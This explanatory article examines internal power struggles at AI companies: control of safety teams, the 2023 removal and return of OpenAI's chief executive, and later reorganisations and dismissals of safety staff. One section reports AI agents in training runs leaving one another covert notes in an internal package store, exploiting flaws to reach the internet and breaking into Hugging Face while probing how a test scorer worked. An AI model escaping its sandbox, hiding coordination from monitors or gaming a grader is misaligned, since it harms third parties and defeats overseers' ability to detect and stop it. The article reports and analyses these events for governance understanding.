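# Internal power struggles at AI labs: reorganisations, executive coups and control of safety research

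## Who holds authority inside an AI company, and what there is to control

Power struggles inside AI companies are conflicts over who decides how a company builds, tests and releases its AI models. Some happen in public, such as when a board removes a chief executive or a researcher resigns with an open letter. Others involve more mundane changes, such as a new manager for a team, a smaller budget or a different rule about who may see a model. These struggles interest outsiders because the firms that build the most capable models also employ many of the researchers who study whether those models are dangerous. Whoever wins a struggle gains some say over what those researchers study and whether anyone acts on their findings.

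A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Their ownership differs a good deal, but the chain of command usually looks familiar: a board of directors appoints a chief executive, who delegates to heads of research, product and security. (Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so its chief executive answers to another company's chief executive.)

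Several kinds of staff do safety-relevant research, meaning research on whether a model behaves as intended, what harm it could do and how to prevent that harm. OpenAI (2025) described how it divides this work in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit. Its alignment researchers work on getting models to follow human intent consistently. Its evaluation staff, whom it then grouped in a "preparedness" team, measure what a model can do and try to forecast catastrophic risks, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or an attack on a computer network. Its platform safety staff write the rules for users, act against people who break them and monitor how released models behave.

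Security staff protect the company's computers and, above all, its model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the company's permission. These jobs overlap more than a staff list suggests. When a model misbehaves in a test, the first sign may be odd network traffic, seen by a security engineer who has no particular reason to think about alignment.

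### The powers that make up control

Control of this research consists of at least eight powers, which different people can hold. The table follows OpenAI's published arrangements where they exist and ordinary technology company practice where they don't, so the details will vary between firms.

| Power | Who usually holds it | How it changes hands |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the leaders of safety teams | Chief executive or head of research | Resignation, a new job title, a change of chief executive |
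| Setting the reporting line (the managers who decide a team's priorities, budget, pay and promotion) | Chief executive and senior executives | A reorganisation, often without a board vote |
| Allotting compute (the processing capacity used to train, run and study models) | Research leadership, within a budget that executives set | A new quota, or a lower place in the queue |
| Choosing research questions | Team leaders, within their managers' priorities | Merging or dissolving a team, or changing what earns promotion |
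| Permitting publication | Research managers, with legal and communications staff | A new review rule, or a contract that lets outsiders publish |
| Granting access to models and their weights | Security and research leadership | Changed permissions, or an agreement with an outside evaluator |
| Stopping training or release | Executives, on the advice of safety staff; on-call engineers for a single run | A rewritten safety framework, a board order, a new law |
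| Dismissing staff | Managers and executives; the board, for the chief executive | A new conduct policy, a change of manager, a vote of directors |

An executive can end a line of research without forbidding it, by moving its leader to another post, delaying its computing jobs until after a product launch, or reassigning its members to teams with other priorities. Each step may have a good business reason, so intent is hard to establish from outside. When Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July 2026, his teams moved under Mia Glaese, the company's head of alignment. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, cited faster training and release cycles and the coordination problems they cause. Gizmodo placed the departure in a long list of earlier ones but conceded that there was no direct evidence of a worse motive. Whether the new reporting line weakened the work depends on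 what happened afterwards to budgets, access and decisions, which announcements rarely cover.

In addition to the powers in the table, there is the power to write the rules. A safety framework is a developer's own document setting out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides. Under the April 2025 text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI can revise this text itself, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it was doing so by August 2026. Outside law now also covers some of these matters. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework that matches its practices to a California statute and to the code of practice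 under the European Union's AI Act, while keeping the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation.

### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority is the right to make a decision under a charter, contract, law or organisation chart. Effective authority is the ability to make that decision last after staff, investors and partners react. OpenAI's board had formal authority but lacked effective authority when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Within five days Altman had a deal to return, after nearly all the employees threatened to leave and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them.

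People without rank can also have more authority in practice than the organisation chart suggests. An engineer on weekend duty may be the only person able to halt an experiment, because no director knows it is running.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between the ability to build a system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. They argue that different parties hold these, with nothing connecting them. Companies build and decide, while outside evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything. They also argue that if a system changes faster than its overseers can understand it and act, the overseers may keep formal authority after losing practical control. The paper draws on governance theory and on older industries such as banking and aviation, and it does not measure how AI companies make decisions. Its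 argument is still a reason to ask whether the holder of any power in the table would learn of a problem early enough to use that power.

### Two meanings of "coup"

Journalists use "executive coup" for an attempt by directors or executives to take control of a company outside an ordinary succession, and many called the events at OpenAI in 2023 a coup. The rival sides use board votes, shares, contracts and staff loyalty to gain control, and the losers can sue, resign or start a competing firm.

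An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power over a state or society by a small group that relies on AI systems instead of human supporters. Plotters in an ordinary coup need soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the ministries running, any of whom may refuse. The worry is that capable enough AI systems could do enough of that work to make refusal matter less, though this is still hypothetical.

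A power struggle inside an AI company and the misuse of its models can each happen without the other. A boardroom fight may end with nothing worse than a new chief executive, and a chief executive who has never been challenged might be better placed to misuse a model than one who has just survived a revolt. The two are connected when whoever controls the company also controls its strongest models and the people who would notice misuse. The winner of a power struggle could then dismiss the evaluators, close their access and decide what they publish. That would not amount to seizing a state, but it would remove several people who might have objected to misuse.

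### The Hugging Face incident

Many later disputes concern an incident in July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents in training runs began in May to leave one another notes in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and by 26 May had exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at the time. On 27 June a monitoring alert led on-call staff to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, and they advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents' activity took Artifactory offline on 4 July; OpenAI blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July. From 8 July agents built a new message board, reached the internet through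 another unknown flaw and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, running code on 41 of its servers and copying four private code repositories. Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research estimated in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They judged that the agents were mostly looking for clues to how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than for the answers themselves; many had been given impossible tasks. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it publicly on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had disclosed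 the intrusion.

For the question of authority, the weeks before the attack matter more than the attack. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders responsible for the security response of 5 July, the day after the outage began, did not know about the message board or understand what communication between agents implied. Yet a team had seen message-board activity in late May, and the responders of 27 June had also identified the board. What these two groups knew did not reach the people who decided to resume testing. Rosenbacke and colleagues put the delay between the first visible signs and an adequate understanding at about two months.

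OpenAI then used several of the powers in the table at once. It quarantined the weights of the research model that had driven most of the activity, delayed some of its largest training runs and tightened access to weights generally. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had also gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

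### What kind of evidence there is

Most of what outsiders know about these conflicts comes from people with a stake in them. For example, such accounts accumulated after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face inquiry, which Balesni had also worked on.

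The first account was a leak. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed people said that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Leaks can reveal facts that no company would volunteer. But readers cannot tell whether the source was an executive, a colleague or someone repeating a rumour, and the source chooses when to leak and which details to include.

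The researchers answered with a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they worked within the company's norms at the time. Former employees know first-hand what they did and what their managers told them, but they know much less about why the company acted, and they have reputations to defend. Korbak's posts, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), contain both first-hand testimony and inference. He reports being told orally that he was fired because of how he communicated with METR. He infers that the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, and he could be right.

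OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It said there had been a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but did not say what it was. Employers have reasons to keep personnel matters private, but outsiders cannot check the accusation because only the company has the results of its investigation.

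A company's statements deserve more weight when they embarrass it. OpenAI had little to gain from publishing the advice of 27 June, so that detail is probably accurate. OpenAI's technical report and METR's report describe the agents' conduct in great detail but cover the managers' conduct in only a few sentences. OpenAI's report gives less detail on how people made decisions because the company's review of those processes was separate and unfinished. METR did not examine how OpenAI handled the incident, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's text.

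The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team and passed responsibility to senior staff within existing teams. A spokesperson told The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that the company had not disbanded the team, but also listed separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all under one head of safety. The two accounts may be closer than the denial suggests. When a dispute is over a word such as "disbanded", a list of who reports to whom is more informative.

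Sworn testimony is the best evidence of motives, because witnesses face penalties for lying and opposing lawyers can confront them with their old messages. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has produced such testimony about the events of 2023. But lawyers ask what helps their case, witnesses may be justifying their own conduct years later, and disputes that never reach court produce no sworn testimony.

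Some reporters also have ties to AI companies. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the news that seven employees were moving to other teams, opens with its author's disclosure that his boyfriend works at Anthropic. That is no reason to doubt the story, but it does show that rivals' employees and the people who cover them move in the same small social circle. The record is also weighted heavily towards OpenAI, which has had the most public quarrels and has published long accounts of some of its failures. A company that leaks less may have fewer conflicts or may just be better at keeping them private.

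## The OpenAI board's dismissal and reinstatement of Sam Altman in 2023

In November 2023, a charity controlled OpenAI. The charity's directors governed a subsidiary that raised money from investors and sold products, but they had no shareholders to answer to. When it announced Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) said that most of the directors were independent and that the independent directors held no equity. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, later testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that she had thought of the organisation as "structured to resist pressure from investors" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

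OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and a co-founder, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder and its chief scientist. The three independent directors were Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A majority required four votes. Altman and Brockman were very unlikely to vote for their own removal, so the independent directors needed Sutskever's vote to remove either of them.

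Sutskever described his thinking in a deposition for the Musk case on 1 October 2025, parts of which appear in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He said he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible. Then several directors left in quick succession, and most of the remaining directors were not "obviously friendly with Sam".

The balance of votes on the board also made a dispute over Toner's seat in October 2023 more important. Toner had co-written a paper which argued that the release of ChatGPT had led competitors to rush out their own products. Altman complained that the paper had harmed the company and sought support for removing her, according to Inc.'s *OpenAI Ex-Board Member Speaks–Barely–About Altman Firing*. The essayist Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quotes, argued that her removal would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could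 have made permanent by appointing friendly directors. Altman would have needed Sutskever to side with him and Brockman, giving them three votes out of five. He had some reason to expect this because Sutskever, by his own testimony, had at one point supported removing Toner.

### From 17 to 22 November

Brockman wrote on X that Altman joined a video call at noon on Friday 17 November with every director except Brockman, and that Sutskever told Altman the board was dismissing him (Fortune, 2023).

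The board announced that it had dismissed Altman because, after "a deliberative review process", it had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as president, and he resigned the same day.

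At a companywide meeting that Friday, Murati said the relationship with Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest outside source of money and computing power, was stable, according to *Interim OpenAI CEO* by Woo, Gardizy and colleagues. Altman meanwhile flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a sort of "government-in-exile". The phrase comes from an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes at length. Altman has said that he was going to accept the dismissal until other people fought back, but he also told the magazine that his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup".

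The directors also met the executive team, who warned them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it could be consistent with the mission, and he thought she had put it even more bluntly. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but at that moment his answer was "definitely" no.

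On the Saturday or Sunday, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who lead Anthropic and had both worked at OpenAI, joined a call about it. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first. He was "very unhappy" with the idea and remembered the other directors, especially Toner, as much more supportive. The talks ended almost at once, after Anthropic raised practical obstacles that he could not specify.

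By Sunday the board had settled on Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. In text messages from the trial evidence, which AIChief reproduces, Altman asked Murati why the directors had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. She answered that they wanted a new chief executive in place that night, and that it would not be her.

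On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. OpenAI employees signed a letter calling on the board to resign and reinstate Altman, and threatening to move to Microsoft otherwise. Good Morning America reported that nearly all of the 800 employees signed, while *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* puts the number above 750. Sutskever also signed, three days after telling Altman he was out. According to Fortune (2026), Sutskever testified in 2026 that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

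On 21 November, the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman, and OpenAI announced the deal late that evening, California time. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman of a new board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not, at first, to the board. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman and Taylor celebrated the outcome in messages to staff. Altman wrote that OpenAI had lost no employees or customers, and welcomed back three researchers who had left and rejoined. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, told the court in 2026 that she had worried about the new directors, who lacked the safety experience of the people they replaced.

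### What the directors held against Altman

The most detailed case against Altman from the time is a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the three independent directors. He had already discussed his concerns with them when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. On the memo's first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He thought dismissal was the right response. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he expected him to find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman. The New Yorker reported about seventy pages of Slack messages, a figure that seems to cover both men.

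Most of the examples that came up in the deposition concern management rather than technology. Altman had told Sutskever and a senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Years earlier, Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever did not think these conditions were fair, and he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them when he should have refused them outright. The memo also covered what Sutskever called "subtle retaliation" against Murati after she gave Altman critical feedback.

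Sutskever's memo was weakly sourced. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. When OpenAI's lawyer went through the document with him, Sutskever conceded that he had not spoken to several people whose experiences or views it described. One passage claimed that the start-up investor Y Combinator, which Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. He never checked with Lightcap because, he said, it "didn't occur to me". He had suggested people for the directors to interview but did not know whether the directors had spoken to them. He told the lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

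Murati has since testified under oath that her concern was that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and answered "not always", according to a reporter's post reproduced by Futurism. She also agreed that he had undermined her and pitted executives against one another, and testified that he had misled her about whether a new model needed a safety review, as Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*. Because so much of Sutskever's memo came from Murati, her testimony doesn't independently confirm it, but it does turn a good part of his hearsay into a firsthand account.

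Toner and McCauley also complained that they could not supervise a chief executive whose information they did not trust. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She also said that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In the same interview, summarised in ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*, she said two executives had brought the board evidence and spoken of "psychological abuse". In court in 2026, she attributed the dismissal to "a pattern of behavior" concerning his honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than to any single cause.

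McCauley gave similar testimony, describing "buckets of concerns" and "repeated crisis events". She said the board was hearing that others at the company had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty. In a 2024 Economist article, she and Toner said several senior leaders had brought them "grave concerns", BGR reported.

The accounts of the three former directors and the former chief technology officer overlap, so they are not four independent accounts. Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever had supplied the documents behind the board's decision, so the senior leaders in her account may be largely the same two people. The directors knew firsthand only what Altman had failed to tell them. According to The Decoder, Taylor and Summers later replied that the model behind ChatGPT had already been available for eight months when ChatGPT came out, and that nobody could have foreseen the product's success.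 That reasonably explains why a chief executive might not have thought the release worth mentioning to the board, but it does not contradict Toner's claim that nobody told the board, and it does not address the investment fund.

### Altman's answer and the law firm's review

Altman told the court in May 2026 that he was "an honest and trustworthy business person". He attributed the conflict to "misunderstandings", criticised how the board had handled his removal and said he had not been trying to deceive the directors, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations. He may well not have known what the memo said in 2023, because Sutskever had made sure he did not see it.

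The New Yorker article describes a tense call after the dismissal in which the directors pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call remembered him saying, "I can't change my personality". Altman did not recall the remark but did not deny it. It sounds like an admission, but he might have said it in exasperation without conceding that he had lied.

The new board formed a committee of Taylor and Summers to oversee an outside review. On 8 December 2023 the committee hired the law firm WilmerHale, which read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown in trust had caused the dismissal and that the board's announcement of 17 November had given its reasons accurately. It found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's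 conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without conducting a full inquiry, warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. After the review Altman rejoined the board, and Taylor and Summers expressed full confidence in him and Brockman.

Very little conduct obliges a board to dismiss anyone, and a board may remove a chief executive simply because it no longer trusts him. The phrase "did not mandate removal" is therefore not an acquittal, though people often treat it as one. Together, the two findings mean that the directors were free either to dismiss Altman or to keep him. The published summary does not address whether he lied.

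It is also hard to judge how much weight the review deserves. OpenAI released only the summary (OODA Loop, 2024), and Toner and McCauley complained that the company had not shared the full report even internally, according to The Decoder. The two directors who supervised the review had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, so a finding that he should be removed would have undone that deal. There is no sign that they steered the lawyers. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, knew of no reason to doubt the two directors' independence but said he was too far removed by then to judge the investigation.

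WilmerHale found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development, which seems to conflict with the directors' own accounts. Toner complained of inaccurate information about safety processes, and Sutskever told another director that he didn't think Altman should have "his finger on the button", according to the opening of the New Yorker article, which ephektikoi reproduces in *Link*. The finding and these accounts can both be true. The directors doubted that Altman would tell them the truth if a product were dangerous, though they do not seem to have thought that any particular product was. Several of them also expected such questions to become much more serious, and McCauley testified that "the stakes were going to get a lot higher".

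### Why a valid vote failed

The directors had the formal authority to dismiss Altman, and no one has shown that their vote of 17 November was invalid. But they also needed staff to follow the interim chief executive's orders and Microsoft to keep supplying computing power.

An employee who disliked Altman's dismissal had little leverage alone. Resigning would have meant giving up a salary and a stake in the company, and OpenAI would have carried on. Microsoft changed this by offering to hire employees as a group, to work under Altman with ample computing power. Each employee could then see from the letter how many colleagues were willing to leave, and by the end the board faced losing nearly everyone at once.

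Even so, the directors could have held out, since the company's rules did not oblige them to give way. Four directors remained after Altman and Brockman were off the board, and when Sutskever changed sides, the other three could outvote him. But holding out made sense only to someone who accepted Toner's point that destroying the company could serve its mission, and the settlement suggests that even the three independent directors were not prepared to act on it.

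The table sets out what each group stood to lose. It is the author's analysis, based on the positions described above, not a record of what anyone said at the time. "Mass departure" means most of the staff moving to Microsoft.

| Group | If the dismissal stands | If there is a mass departure | If Altman returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | A leader most of them wanted, and perhaps some of the value of their shares | Most of the value of their shares, though probably not their jobs | Little, except for anyone who had sided with the board |
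| Microsoft | A chief executive it trusted, and confidence in a board that had given it no warning | Much of the value of its investment, partly offset by gaining the staff | Very little |
| Other investors | Some of the value of their stakes, with no vote to reverse the decision | Nearly everything | Very little |
| Directors | Goodwill and reputation, but no authority | The organisation they were supposed to oversee | Their seats, in three cases out of four, and their hold over the chief executive |

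Altman's return was the least damaging outcome for everyone except the directors. Microsoft was also better protected than the other investors, because only it could hire the staff their investments depended on. This made its job offer to them credible, and the other investors had every reason to press for a settlement before anyone accepted. The board was designed so that its independent directors held no shares, which kept financial interests from swaying them but also left them with nothing to bargain with.

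### Preparation, equity and structure

One explanation for the failure is that the directors prepared badly and then said too little. Sutskever, who took part, called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". WilmerHale's findings about the shortened timetable and the lack of warning fit this, and so does the choice of Murati as interim chief. Her complaints had made up much of the memo, and the board declared its "utmost confidence" in her, but within days she texted Altman that she hoped Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could "help undo this". Sutskever had not expected the employees to "feel strongly either way", so the directors had no plan for a revolt.

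The directors' silence also gave Altman's supporters several days to describe events with little contradiction. The examples that might have persuaded some employees came out in podcasts and depositions between six months and two and a half years later. The directors may have been protecting their sources, and they were under pressure themselves. Toner told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the company had used an "intimidation tactic" to get her to restore Altman (Fortune, 2023).

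The two people who knew the most about the complaints against Altman did not stand by his dismissal. Sutskever had written the memo and Murati had supplied much of its evidence, yet he signed the staff letter and she hoped for a reversal. Publishing the memo on 17 November would no doubt have swayed some employees, but perhaps not enough of them, since Sutskever himself changed his mind without learning anything new about Altman.

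A second explanation is that staff were protecting their money, or were loyal to Altman, or both. Employees held equity, and the press had reported that autumn on a plan to let them sell shares to outside investors, which the dismissal put in doubt. The near-unanimous letter is consistent with a financial motive, but also with staff admiring Altman, fearing for their projects or noticing that everyone else had signed. Someone who wanted to protect their OpenAI shares could sensibly sign the threat to move to Microsoft, even though moving would have left those shares worth little, in the hope that the threat would work and nobody would have to leave.

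Sutskever is the only signatory who has explained his motives under oath. He said he wanted to save the company and had not been worried about losing his equity. On his lawyer's instructions, he declined to say what the equity was worth. His testimony is poor evidence of what the several hundred engineers who signed were thinking, because he was a founder who had just led the dismissal.

A structural explanation is that the board did not control the resources OpenAI needed. On 19 November, while the outcome was still open, Fortune (2023) quoted its journalist Jeremy Kahn calling the company's structure "basically a time bomb". OpenAI depended on Microsoft for most of its cash and computing power, which he thought gave Microsoft control that it did not have on paper. Microsoft had committed at least $13 billion but had delivered only part of it. The brief talks with Anthropic also support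 this explanation, because directors who could have run the company with their own people and money would have had less reason to consider handing its leadership to a rival on the first weekend.

Dependence on Microsoft does not explain the timing, though. On the Friday, Murati was telling staff that Microsoft still had confidence in OpenAI, and the company was just as dependent on Microsoft then as it was on the Monday. If employees had been indifferent to the dismissal, as Sutskever expected, Microsoft might have complained but continued the partnership, since most of what it had paid for would still have been there. Even with billions of its own in the bank, the board would have been in serious trouble if nearly all of its staff had left.

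The structural account therefore best explains why the board could not survive a revolt, and poor preparation is the main explanation for why it faced one so quickly. It is unclear how much of the revolt was motivated by money and how much by loyalty, because employees could have signed the letter demanding Altman's return for either reason.

Better preparation would have risked exposing the plan, because the directors would have had to tell more people about it to conduct a full inquiry, brief Microsoft, sound out senior staff or let Altman respond. They had exactly four votes, and one came from a director who had recently been willing to remove Toner. If Altman had found out and won back one director, the vote would have been tied at three to three and he would have stayed. Secrecy protected the majority, but it also meant that on 17 November hardly anyone whose cooperation the board needed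 had agreed to help.

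## Moving safety teams: dissolution, mergers and new reporting lines

Executives can break up a safety team without a vote, and their changes usually last. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, needed four votes to dismiss Altman, and he had a deal to return within five days.

A break-up often begins when a team's leader resigns or takes another post. Executives may then split the team instead of appointing a successor. Its members join other groups, and its duties go to managers who already have targets of their own, such as finishing a training run or shipping a product. The team can lose its right to object without anyone abolishing it, because much of that right was probably informal. The leader sat in on launch meetings, could take a complaint to the chief executive, and had colleagues who expected to hear from her before a release. When her job disappears, so does her place in those meetings,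 and her former staff may not notice until the next launch.

Suppose an evaluation needs two more weeks and the release is due in one. If different managers run the evaluation and the release, they will argue, and if neither gives way they will take it to someone more senior. If one manager runs both, she decides alone, perhaps sensibly, and nobody above her learns there was a choice.

Rights set out in a written policy are harder to lose in a reorganisation. Dissolving a team does not remove the Safety Advisory Group's right to recommend safeguards, because the *Preparedness Framework* grants it. But the group can judge only the test results others bring it, and a reorganisation can change who does the testing and who they answer to.

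### OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised it a share of the company's compute. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. Both left in May 2024, six months after the board crisis, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The company said it was integrating the team's members more deeply into its wider research. Leike, however, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

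Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) and that only about 16 remained by August. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated walkout. These are estimates from a critic who had left four months earlier, but the drop would still be large if he were off by several people.

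In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, from the Preparedness team, which he had set up the year before, to a job researching reasoning. The team continued without him. OpenAI's leaders told staff that the new job was a "bigger role within the research organization", but a person who had seen the announcement told The Information that it didn't look nearly as prominent as his old one. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a research leader can have more staff and a bigger budget than the head of a testing team but less say over releases.

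OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, saying he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. OpenAI then moved his staff to other teams. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with him, left about a month later. She told colleagues that after his departure and the end of the team, she thought she could pursue the company's mission more effectively from outside, though she was grateful that OpenAI had supported her work on some neglected subjects.

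In February 2026 OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team, sixteen months after creating it, and moved its seven employees elsewhere. The company called this a routine reorganisation. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", then resigned in July. Mission Alignment's main job was helping employees and the public understand OpenAI's mission. The Next Web describes it as Superalignment's successor, which is misleading because Superalignment did technical research on controlling models.

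Lists of dissolved safety teams often don't show how close each team was to release decisions. At OpenAI, AGI Readiness gave advice, and Superalignment worked on problems that its members expected to become urgent years later. Neither team routinely tested products before launch. Closing them may have weakened OpenAI's research or its willingness to hear unwelcome advice, but it removed little formal power to delay a release. The Preparedness team and the safety systems group, which both changed in the summer of 2026, were much closer to release decisions.

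Heidecke joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and had run safety systems since 2024. He left in July, a few days after Achiam resigned, according to Gizmodo, and his teams moved under Glaese. She became vice-president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under her, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which summarises a Wired report. Glaese reports to Chen, the chief research officer, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, published by the small newsletter aidatumpoint. The claim is consistent with Chen having announced the change himself. If it is right, the executive in charge of developing better models is now also in charge of the people who check them. According to The Next Web, the change was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put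 safety under a head of research.

The Financial Times dated the disputed break-up of the Preparedness team to the end of July, a couple of weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI preparedness team* that nobody seemed to have lost a job, but no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI's denial came a day later and answers part of this complaint. The separate research leaders report to Jain, the head of safety, so at least one person does see everything. Constantin added the denial to the article and conceded that she should have asked for comment before publishing. At that point the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

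Whether those leaders still form a team depends on whether they share staff and a budget, and whether anyone's main job is to compare risks. A model that is fairly good at biology, hacking and running its own experiments might be more dangerous than any single test score suggests, and a specialist in one subject could easily miss that. Jain may be making the comparison herself, but she also runs the rest of safety systems.

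That summer, OpenAI also lost Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). It fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni in the autumn, as Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026) reported.

But OpenAI was losing other executives too. Its product chief, the head of its video generator Sora and its technology chief for business customers all left on the same day in April. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, stepped down in July because of a chronic illness. The revenue chief, Denise Dresser, and Brad Lightcap, an executive for eight years, left in August. Brockman said that people scrutinise every departure from OpenAI more than they do at other organisations, according to Mint's *OpenAI leadership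 exits*. He has an obvious interest in that explanation, but nobody has published departure rates for comparable safety and non-safety staff. Without them, a count of resignations can't show that OpenAI was driving safety people out.

How OpenAI fills vacancies is slightly better evidence. It replaced its revenue chief immediately but closed the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams after their leaders left. However, it also chose not to replace Simo and gave her responsibilities to Brockman.

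### Who held which powers in November 2026

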